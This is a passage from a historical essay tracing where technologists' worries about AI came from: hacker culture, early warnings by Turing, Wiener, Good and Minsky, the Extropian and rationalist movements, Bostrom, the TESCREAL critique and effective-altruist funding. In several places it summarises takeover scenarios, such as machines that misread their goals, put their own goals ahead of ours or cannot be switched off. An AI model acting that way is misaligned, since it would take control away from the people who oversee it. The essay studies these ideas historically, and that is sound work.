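Computing was also a subculture, especially among hackers in the old sense of people who program for the love of it. The Jargon File includes a composite sketch of the typical hacker, which its editor, Eric Raymond, revised after about a hundred users of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, commented on a draft. This hacker reads all kinds of things, especially science and science fiction, and the sketch also includes science fiction among the hobbies that are part of the culture.

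The sketch is a self-portrait by people who enjoyed being hackers, and it has no quantitative data behind it. Its one major strength as evidence is that they drew it long before anyone wanted to explain why technologists take up AI safety.

SF-LOVERS, a mailing list for science fiction fans, was among the first large lists on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network and the ancestor of the internet. It was hugely popular, though it had nothing to do with the network's research and some administrators disapproved. People got access to the ARPANET mainly through universities, laboratories and military contractors, so the list's readers mostly worked or studied in places with powerful computers. Another early list, HUMAN-NETS, carried speculation about what would happen once everybody was on a network. Subscribers could read a technical query, an opinion of a new novel and a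 forecast of the next century at the same terminal, often from the same colleagues. The Extropian list of the 1990s used much the same format.

Ray Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth project and later founded the mathematical theory of prediction by short programs. He was part of this culture before it had a computer network. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a memoir of her late husband, Grace Solomonoff (2026) recalls that he was president of the science fiction club at the University of Chicago and "quite influenced" by the genre. She includes a 1965 photograph of him at a science fiction convention.

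Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote an afterword in 1984 for *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about hackers. Using *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and several novels as examples, he warned that people who let a powerful servant choose how to achieve their goals may discover too late that it has misinterpreted those goals. He most feared programs that make themselves steadily more powerful, since a small, careless design mistake could lead them to put their own goals ahead of ours. This is close to the full AI safety argument.

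An engineer could discuss a machine takeover on SF-LOVERS and its successors without embarrassment. Thousands of people read them, but there is no sign that this made more than a handful worry about AI.

### Warnings without a movement

Alan Turing was the first famous computer scientist to say publicly that machines might take over. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes two of his radio talks from 1951. In one, Turing argues that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He says we should expect them at some stage "to take control" in the way Samuel Butler described in *Erewhon*. In the other, he calls the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and says we would feel greatly humbled even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

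Fiction is a documented source of computing culture's warnings about machines. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve into its masters. Turing listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and his mother later wrote that the book had "possibly" set him thinking about how to build an intelligent machine. Butler had taken the idea from Darwin's theory of evolution, and he titled an 1863 version of the chapters "Darwin among the Machines".

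Turing expected machines to overtake us, but he does not seem to have been very worried about it. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who thought themselves irreplaceable, and believes Turing hoped intelligent machines would spread power more widely. The 1950 paper supports this reading, because in it Turing makes fun of the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful and we should therefore hope they are impossible.

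Wiener had read Butler too and thought people had dismissed him too quickly, but he based his own case mainly on the programs of the day. IBM's checkers-playing machines could learn from their games, and after ten to twenty hours of play and training they could beat the people who had programmed them. Their makers therefore no longer had complete control over how they played. Wiener also used stories to illustrate his argument, though it would be just as strong without them. The best is W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

 

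Technical reasoning is also the best documented source of the ideas about intelligent machines held by I. J. Good, the mathematician known for his remark about the last invention people need ever make. In 1962 he reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Newton for a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. His notes refer to Turing, Minsky and the perceptron, an early neural network, but not to any fiction.

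In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) develops the idea from a theory of how groups of brain cells work together, and expects the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that Good told an interviewer in 1996 that work on neural networks had prompted him to write the paper. Good had also worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, and the two had talked about intelligent machines. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so Good's influence on fiction is easier to establish than fiction's influence on him.

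Good's fear grew with age. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, but he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

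Solomonoff worried early. As a student he called for a conference of scientists on the possibilities and dangers of cybernetics, and according to Grace Solomonoff nobody responded. Both fiction and technical reading are on record for him, since he was following Wiener's work at the time as well as running the science fiction club. By contrast, the argument of Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is pure extrapolation. He lets c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, x for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

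dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that spending adds researchers faster when computing is cheap, and the second that computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of constant size would halve the price every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

In Solomonoff's equations, the community's growth rate depends on the square of its size, c, so the community becomes infinitely large after a finite time, about eleven years at the rate of spending he thought reasonable. He knew that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid, but he still expected at least a hundredfold increase. He worried about "future shock", as if all the great inventions of the past century had arrived in a single year. No machine in his essay escapes human control, and he hoped that machines would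 explain the new technologies and predict the effects of using them.

### What prompted Bill Joy

Few people had a fuller background in computing culture than Bill Joy. He wrote much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, often working through the night, and co-founded Sun Microsystems. As a teenager he read Heinlein and Asimov's *I, Robot* and watched *Star Trek*. Yet in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) writes that nothing about how he got involved with computers suggested he would have to face the dangers of technology.

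Bill Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the futurist Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference. Joy had heard talk of intelligent robots before and had dismissed it as science fiction, but Kurzweil, whom he respected, told him they were a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, in which Joy was most disturbed by a passage about people drifting into dependence on machines they could no longer turn off. He then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician and terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy went on to read Hans Moravec, who expected robots to succeed humans, and flew to Los Angeles to consult the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

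The documented source is therefore a personal contact, which mattered to Joy because his technical judgement had changed. Until about a year before he wrote, he had thought that chips would stop improving around 2010. Progress in molecular electronics persuaded him that they could keep improving for another thirty years, and that by 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

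Joy thought of fiction again only after he met Kurzweil. While thinking about Kurzweil and the others, he remembered a novel about an engineered plague, and the Borg, the half-robotic hive in *Star Trek*. He asked himself why such stories, which are common in science fiction, had not worried him earlier, and concluded that people are used to scientific breakthroughs and accept new things without question. This weakens any explanation that relies on background alone, because he had decades of books, programming and late nights but did not worry until he met Kurzweil. That background may have made him readier to believe Kurzweil, but his account gives at least as much credit to Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

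Joy's fear also went beyond AI safety. He worried that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might all produce things that copy themselves out of control, and he wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. Kurzweil, who had alarmed him, replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable, and he called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

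### A recurring idea and no profession

Besides these five, the *Timeline of AI safety* also lists Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who in 1979 described how hard it would be to align very intelligent machines' goals with ours, and Mitchell Waldrop, who in 1987 called for a theory of machine ethics in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Evidently people in or near computing could arrive at the idea without a movement to introduce them to it.

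The technologists who warned about machines did not all arrive at the idea on their own. Turing and Wiener had both read Butler, Good had talked with Turing, Solomonoff had studied Wiener, and Joy took the idea from Kurzweil and Moravec. There may have been only two or three independent discoveries. Lists of forerunners also leave out the many thousands of other people who worked in computing between 1951 and 2000. As far as the record shows, nearly all of them ignored the idea or thought it silly. If computing culture makes people more likely to worry about AI, the effect must be weak.

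Those who raised the alarm then went back to their usual work. Wiener came closest to an exception. He returned to the subject in a short book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, but died in 1964, the year it came out. Good remained a statistician, though in 1970 he proposed an association to discuss the implications of machine intelligence and the safeguards it would need, and hoped people would discuss both thoroughly by 1980. Solomonoff spent his life on prediction, and Joy became a venture capitalist.

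Researchers may reasonably have put the problem off because nobody could test safeguards on an ultraintelligent machine in 1970. But this does not explain the timing very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute to work on the problem in July 2000, three months after Joy's article, when AI was still a long way from anything Good had described. The institute had no better machines to study than Joy did, but it had people willing to work on the problem full time and others willing to pay them.

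## Transhumanists and rationalists as the source

The founders of the Singularity Institute wanted to build a superintelligence soon, and did not start it as a safety organisation. Anyone who thinks that movements brought AI safety to technologists therefore has to explain how these enthusiasts came to fear the machine they had set out to build, and how their fear reached the people who started AI companies. Much of this can be traced because the people involved argued on public mailing lists and blogs that anyone can still read.

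### The Extropian list

The name "Extropian" is a play on entropy, the natural tendency towards decay, which Extropians thought living beings should be able to defy. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) identifies several Extropians who later mattered to AI safety. Nick Bostrom was a Swedish student of philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and Anders Sandberg, another Swede, later worked for him at Oxford. Eric Drexler, whose hopes of confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticised, was also an Extropian, as was the young Yudkowsky. Other members helped to start the cryptocurrency industry. Transhumanists of this kind took vitamins, arranged to have their bodies frozen and hoped to upload their minds to computers. They looked forward to superintelligence because it could provide everything else they wanted.

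Yudkowsky had left school early. According to the New Statesman (2025), he discovered transhumanism in Ed Regis's book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, and the singularity in Vinge's writing. On message boards he met the economist Robin Hanson, who influenced his ideas and later published him on the blog Overcoming Bias. He started his own message board, Shock Level 4, and wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI", which attracted enough collaborators to found the institute.

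Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for technology began in childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a major influence, *A Step Farther Out*, a non-fiction book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle that he read at age nine. Pournelle was answering people who predicted imminent famine and people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. Yudkowsky concluded that scientists and engineers were the good side in a very long fight. He also came to believe that anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits was either seeking applause or secretly hoping to ban something.

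The shared background was there at the start of the movement, but it made Yudkowsky strongly averse to warnings. He had to get over his upbringing before he could take up AI safety.

### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In the 1990s Yudkowsky argued for building a superintelligence as fast as possible. If some things really are good, he reasoned, a superintelligence would be clever enough to discover which, and it would do them. If nothing is good, then no outcome is worse than any other, so building the machine couldn't do any harm.

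The argument fails at the step from discovering what is good to doing it. Someone could copy a superintelligence that always does the right thing and make one small addition that reverses all its goals. The copy would be just as clever and know just as well what is right, but it would do the opposite. Intelligence alone therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and the designers have to get the goals right before they switch the machine on.

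*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how Yudkowsky accepted this in stages. He first admitted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but still believed that if people survived until the singularity, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. Later he admitted that designers had to think about "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, without really believing that they might fail. In late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He realised that "Nature was allowed to kill me" and stopped planning to write code until he understood the problem.

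This is a first-hand account of the most important step in the story, but Yudkowsky wrote it six years later, when he was teaching other people how to change their minds and a good example was useful to him. In its favour, the change put his standing at risk. He says that people who hoped to build general AI looked down on anyone who admitted to not being ready to program. He changed his mind because he thought he had found a mistake in an argument, not because of a novel, a film or the behaviour of any AI system. No system in 2002 came close to what he was worried about.

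LessWrong gave the corrected argument a large readership from 2009. Both essays belong to a long series that Yudkowsky wrote for Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, most of it about how to think clearly on any subject. A programmer could start reading for the probability theory and reach the posts about the danger from AI a few weeks later, when he already trusted the author. The Singularity Institute gave up trying to be the first to build a superintelligence and worked instead on the mathematics of safe ones. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

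### Bostrom at Oxford

Bostrom reached a similar position through philosophy. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. By 2001, according to Ough, Bostrom was writing about existential risks, including machine intelligence, that might prevent humanity from reaching a transhuman future. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* explained why someone who longs for that future should put safety before speed.

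In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) quotes the central calculation: if our descendants settle the local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner, more than 10²⁹ additional human lives become possible. Preventing extinction still matters more than hurrying, because a civilisation on that scale could last for billions of years. A delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas extinction would lose all of them.

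To compare a delay with a reduction in extinction risk, let V be the value of the whole future and T its length in years. A delay of d years loses roughly V × d/T. Lowering the probability of extinction by p gains p × V. The loss and the gain are equal when d = pT, so if T is a billion years, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

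An Extropian could accept this argument without giving up any of their hopes. This may explain why so many people who wanted superintelligence began to worry about it but still wanted it. The numbers also seem likely to put off most people who don't already expect to colonise galaxies.

In 2005 James Martin, an entrepreneur who made his fortune in information technology, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which at first had only a few people and funding for three years. Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point in winning Martin over, though according to institute legend he did it at a dinner.

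The institute's early research was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement. Its staff began to spend much more time on AI in the early 2010s, when machine learning was improving quickly. The Extropians had been ready to think about superintelligence for more than a decade, so progress in AI probably explains the timing better than their philosophy does.

FHI brought these ideas into a university. Bostrom published research with Yudkowsky, who had no degree and had until then worked outside universities. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had more conventional training, visited the institute before they helped to create the method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Christiano, who warned his Toronto audience of a takeover, therefore had direct contact with this circle, though he may have first picked up that worry elsewhere.

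### The founders of DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, is the best-documented link between the movement and an AI company. Legg, a New Zealander, had written his master's thesis on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. In a 2023 interview he said he had formed his expectations about AI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book that had disturbed Bill Joy when he read it in draft.

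Wikipedia's article *Shane Legg* says that before his doctorate he worked at Webmind, a start-up founded by Ben Goertzel. Goertzel, a former Extropian, helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020) introduces him as a former director of research at MIRI. An older version of the Wikipedia article reports that the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, but it cites only a self-published blog.

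The comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Legg argued with Yudkowsky in the autumn of 2008, are better evidence. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky planned to work out how to make AI friendly before building it. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would miss important things, and that the work would take longer than building the first powerful AI. Since many other groups were at work with fewer scruples, he told Yudkowsky that the institute's efforts were unlikely to affect the future of humanity. Another reader replied that if Legg was right, "we're all doomed". Yudkowsky answered that friendliness cannot be added to a finished machine as a separate part, because it affects the design of the whole.

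Two years before DeepMind existed, its co-founder Shane Legg knew the argument for AI safety well enough to dispute the strategy with Yudkowsky, its leading advocate. Legg took the danger seriously. In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, he gave LessWrong an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* describes as very candid about the risks of AI. But he still chose to build the technology. His contact with the movement seems to have interested him in the problem without convincing him of Yudkowsky's solution.

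The movement also helped DeepMind find money. According to later press accounts, Hassabis and Legg first met the investor Peter Thiel in 2010 through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and Thiel became one of their first backers. The evidence for this link is mainly what people remembered years later. The link also concerns money for building AI, so it is weak evidence about why anyone worried about AI.

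Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, is a clearer case of a technologist whom the movement persuaded. He has often said he became concerned after reading Yudkowsky's essays. Truthdig notes that he was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations devoted to existential risk.

*Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), posted on a physics blog the day after Tallinn spoke at a conference in Copenhagen that August, is an eyewitness report of him spreading the argument himself. According to the post, he told the audience he had no doubt that people would soon create an AI superior to humans, and that he feared it would wipe us out. The blogger would have liked to say something intelligent in reply but didn't know much about the topic. Apparently the idea could still be new to a well-read scientist in 2011, and she heard it from someone who had learned it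 from Yudkowsky.

### "Superintelligence" and OpenAI

Around this time Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. It opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them build nests. One of them, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should learn to tame owls before they bring one home. The others think finding an egg will be hard enough and leave to look for one.

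Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the same argument as Yudkowsky's essays in a form that busy executives could read and comfortably cite. Bostrom stresses that more resources would help a machine pursue almost any goal, and that its makers may not get a second chance to make it safe.

Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Early the next year Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that the book was "the best thing I've seen" on the subject. They announced OpenAI that December. Both statements are first-hand and date from before the two men had an AI company to promote together.

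The founders knew and admired Bostrom's argument, but that does not show that his book made them worry. In June 2014, shortly before the book appeared, Musk told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI because he thought it might be dangerous, and he mentioned *The Terminator*. Bostrom may only have given him a more respectable way to describe a fear he already had.

Altman later gave the movement more credit. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. This is very direct testimony, but Altman was also arguing that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AI, and he may have enjoyed saying so to a man who wanted it stopped.

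Some of the best evidence for the movement explanation comes from people who had the same background but were not impressed. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Émile Torres, Timnit Gebru recalled that more than ten years earlier she had heard about an effective altruism conference where Thiel said that anyone who wanted to save the world should work on AI. She thought this was ridiculous. She said that people with such views were on the fringe at the time, and that many AI researchers laughed when Musk compared AI to invoking the devil.

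Those researchers had spent their lives around computers, and plenty of them must have read science fiction, but that wasn't enough to make them receptive. The worry was concentrated in a small network of people who read the same websites and went to the same conferences.

Knowing transhumanists and rationalists was not always enough to make someone take up AI safety. In *Book Review*, a 2019 review of a book about the rationalists, the computer scientist Aaronson writes that he had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006. Yet for years he regarded worries about murderous AIs as a distraction from climate change, and parts of the community seemed to him like a cult.

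Aaronson gives four reasons for drawing closer. The rationalists had stood by him when strangers attacked him online, he admired the writing of one of them, Scott Alexander, AI had made astounding progress, and AI safety researchers had begun publishing papers on problems he could imagine working on. The papers began to appear around the time his former student Christiano left quantum computing to join the field. Even then, Aaronson did not know whether the danger was worth worrying about in the next five hundred years. Of his four reasons, only the progress of AI has much to do with whether the danger is real.

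### The TESCREAL thesis

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres make the larger claim that the same people's ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the roots of these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. The seven ideologies are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that the singularity is coming and will transform everything), cosmism (roughly, transhumanism extended to the whole universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

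Torres and Gebru coined the word "TESCREAL" because their paper was becoming impossible to write. Torres explained in a conversation with Gebru that whenever the two mentioned Bostrom, they had to add that he was a transhumanist, had been an Extropian, expected the singularity, was close to the cosmist Goertzel, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Other names needed lists almost as long.

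Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, describes the evidence as a mixture of leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting about projects and money, and historical work on eugenics and transhumanism. From this Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies have four things in common:

- a shared ancestry in the eugenics of the early twentieth century, and communities that still overlap;
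- a belief in both a coming utopia and a possible apocalypse;
- discriminatory attitudes, especially a preoccupation with IQ;
- great influence in the technology industry, backed by tens of billions of dollars from present and former billionaires.

In Truthdig, Torres traces transhumanism's ancestry to Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The evidence about attitudes is a racist email on intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s. Bostrom later apologised for using a slur in it, but Torres objects that he did not withdraw the email's claim about intelligence.

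On this view, AI safety grew out of the fears of people pursuing a utopian project. Torres writes that longtermists pioneered the field so that AI would turn out to be a "God" rather than a "demon". Gebru and Torres also think talk of extinction does harm by letting companies call themselves safety organisations while releasing products that nobody can test properly. A system meant to do everything has no defined use to test it against. They think engineers should instead build systems with a narrow, well-defined purpose.

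Ahmed (2026) adopts the thesis in *Whose Safety?*, a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, and adds that fear of the apocalypse drives members of the bundle to build general AI first, rather than deterring them. This is a good explanation of why people build a technology they fear, which otherwise looks like hypocrisy. A founder who believes that somebody will build a superintelligence soon, and that a careless builder might kill everyone, has a reason to start his own company. Musk and Altman's decision to found OpenAI fits this pattern.

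Gebru and Torres are right that the same names keep turning up. Every link from the Extropian list to *Superintelligence* involves people they would include. The weakness in their argument is how it defines membership. In Truthdig, Torres defines a TESCREAList as "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", which doesn't require a person to believe any of them. Andreessen, who thinks the chance of AI killing us is very low, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile next to "embracer of variance".

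If the bundle includes both Andreessen and Yudkowsky, belonging to it can't be what makes someone worry about AI. Torres more or less accepts this, and told Gebru that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AI is to kill everybody. The thesis was designed to explain why companies are trying to build general AI, and it explains that better than why some of the builders are frightened.

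In their paper, Gebru and Torres qualify their claim, allowing that not everyone working towards general AI holds these views and that many people may not notice how close they are to them. Torres goes further in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, stating that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia" and that the framework identifies its root causes. However, Torres had earlier said in Truthdig that profit also motivated Microsoft and Google.

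The eugenic ancestry may well affect whose future transhumanists imagine when they speak of humanity's, which is Ahmed's concern. But it doesn't help explain why a programmer would worry about a machine with badly chosen goals, an idea Norbert Wiener had without prompting from transhumanists. Bristow and colleagues draw a useful distinction between a concept, such as justice, and the conceptions of it that different groups hold. They treat the ideas under the TESCREAL label as part of one conception of AI safety, and think that people who object to it can develop a better one.

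### Was safety a rebranding?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she wrote her paper, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism" and regards the emphasis on safety as part of the disguise.

In Gleiberman's account, the Extropians' hostility to government had by the late 1990s begun to embarrass members who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, wrote a strategy document that advised transhumanists to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and promise technologies that were safe and fairly distributed. Transhumanists then began to present their projects as humanitarian aid. Also in 2002, the Singularity Institute told donors that bringing about the singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given sum of money. Gleiberman argues that when this still sounded too optimistic,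 transhumanists instead stressed the dangers of the technologies they wanted. She calls this inoculation, by which she means admitting a project's flaws in advance to protect it from attack.

She is right about how much stayed the same. She compares the Extropians' published goals with the projects that Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund supported twenty years later, and finds them strikingly similar. Yudkowsky also remained a transhumanist after he became frightened. In December 2002, around the time he changed his mind, he still wanted organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, according to a message quoted by a reader of his 2008 essay.

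But her explanation of the change itself doesn't fit the dates very well. Bostrom was already writing about existential risks in 2001, before Hughes recommended safety as a strategy. Yudkowsky's turn in 2002 lost him standing among the people whose respect he wanted, and it is hard to see what he gained with anyone else, since hardly anybody outside the movement had an opinion about superintelligence.

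Yudkowsky's later record does not look like a disguise either. He has campaigned to stop superintelligence research, which someone who wanted superintelligence and talked about safety only to make it acceptable would not do. His recent book with his colleague Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Gleiberman's argument works better for people who stress the dangers of AI while selling it.

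### Brennan's reply

In an essay on the "bungle" of TESCREAL, Ozy Brennan nonetheless agrees with Gebru and Torres that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions an outsider would find very odd. Both think that there is nothing special about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do a great deal to shape it, and that intelligent beings descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the acronym is useful for pointing out that these assumptions are controversial, which people who talk mostly to one another can stop noticing.

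Brennan objects to treating a set of shared assumptions as a creed. Rationalists and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument past some point even if they can't say what is wrong with it. Some accept the danger from AI but reject the view that a huge population of less happy people could be better than a small happy one. Others work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. If people pick and choose like this, knowing that someone belongs to one of the seven groups doesn't tell us much about whether they belong to the other six.

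Brennan also argues that the quarrel about priorities is mostly over facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Torres had complained that longtermists neglect climate change for the sake of imaginary future people. Brennan answers that anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within thirty years has reason enough to worry, because their own children would die, while people who don't expect this will worry more about the climate.

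This seems right about what the argument for AI safety requires, but it oversimplifies the history. The argument needs a claim about what machines will be able to do and another about how hard it is to give them the right goals, and neither depends on 10²⁹ lives in another galaxy. But philosophy had a lot to do with who was willing to spend the years around 2002 thinking about those two claims, when most AI researchers would have laughed at them.

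In a footnote, Brennan adds that many people in technology, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies. Brennan gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, and Gebru and Torres say something similar. It limits what we can conclude from the documented contacts, which connect the movement with a few founders, donors and researchers, among them Legg, Tallinn, Altman and Christiano. An engineer who joined one of their companies in 2023 and worries about AI may have got the idea from a colleague, the news or an AI model she uses.

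Near the end of the essay Brennan remarks that discussion of the future should include more people who "didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16". This is a joke at the expense of Brennan's own side, but it also suggests that the seven groups may overlap so much because they all recruited people who had been the same sort of teenager. If so, that shared background would help explain who kept reading Yudkowsky's essays, and the essays would explain what those readers came to fear. Yudkowsky's own history fits, since his childhood reading made him care about the singularity long before an argument made him afraid of it. Tallinn and Legg can both name what they read as adults, but that doesn't tell us whether someone with a different adolescence would have stopped reading.

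## Effective altruism as the source of money, careers and companies

In 2012, a programmer who had finished Yudkowsky's essays and wanted a job in AI safety had almost nowhere to apply. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations and research groups in technical AI safety. By its dates, only four started before 2014: Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, DeepMind, and the work of Professor Roman Yampolskiy. More than fifty started in 2021 or later.

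Effective altruists paid for a large part of that growth and advised students to join the field. EA arguably drew technologists in by turning a scattered worry into a profession, with salaries, training courses and a recognised way in. Earlier enthusiasts could persuade readers that AI was dangerous but could seldom offer them jobs.

### How AI rose up the list

Effective altruism (EA) began with charities for the world's poorest people. Its founders, among them the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, noticed that some charities do far more good per pound than others and asked donors to choose by results. Malaria nets and deworming pills did well on this test. It isn't obvious how people who cared about such programs came to worry about superintelligence.

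The connection is a method for comparing problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity that MacAskill co-founded in 2011, uses it to tell people what to work on. In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, Ahmed recalls the charity's early argument that AI safety was important and tractable but neglected, because everybody was working on AI ethics and nobody on existential risk. Effective altruists often write the method as a product:

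good per extra dollar = (good per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

The three factors are scale, tractability and neglectedness. If the world spends $10 million a year on one problem and $10 billion on another, an extra $1 million increases spending on the first by 10% and on the second by 0.01%. If the problems are equally large and tractable, the money does a thousand times as much good on the neglected one.

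Neglectedness was the easiest part of the case for AI safety to make, since the whole field probably spent only a few million dollars a year in the early 2010s. But neglect may also be a sign that a problem isn't real, because people sensibly neglect imaginary problems. To argue for the problem's scale, effective altruists could cite Bostrom's calculations about future generations, or simply the number of people now alive. Tractability was the weak point, because nobody had an advanced AI to experiment on.

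Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and one of the movement's most influential figures, at first rejected the case for AI safety. In 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend the institute to donors. He argued, among other things, that advanced AI might work like a map program, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to people.

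By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. That year he estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did within twenty years. He assessed the risks from AI for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and made reducing them a major priority. He had known Yudkowsky's arguments for at least four years by then, so hearing them can't have been enough to persuade him.

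The same method now gives a less clear answer. If a single funder spends $1 billion a year, an extra $1 million increases the total by at most 0.1%, which makes the neglectedness argument at least a hundred times weaker than it was at $10 million. Ahmed points out to Overthink that the field is no longer neglected and asks what it will do with its power. A defender can fairly reply that tractability has improved, because researchers can now test their ideas on capable systems. But two of the formula's three factors are largely guesswork, so people will rarely have to drop a cause they already believe in because of it.

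### Where the money came from

In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety from 2015, when very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about AI. Its early grants went mostly to new research centres and training programmes. Effective altruists call this field-building, which the EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety as an intellectual community.

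The sums are now much larger. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

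A much smaller grant is better evidence about recruitment. Coefficient Giving gave $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant twelve days after the first conversation. EA money will have helped recruit any mathematicians who take up AI safety because of the institute, even if they have never heard of EA.

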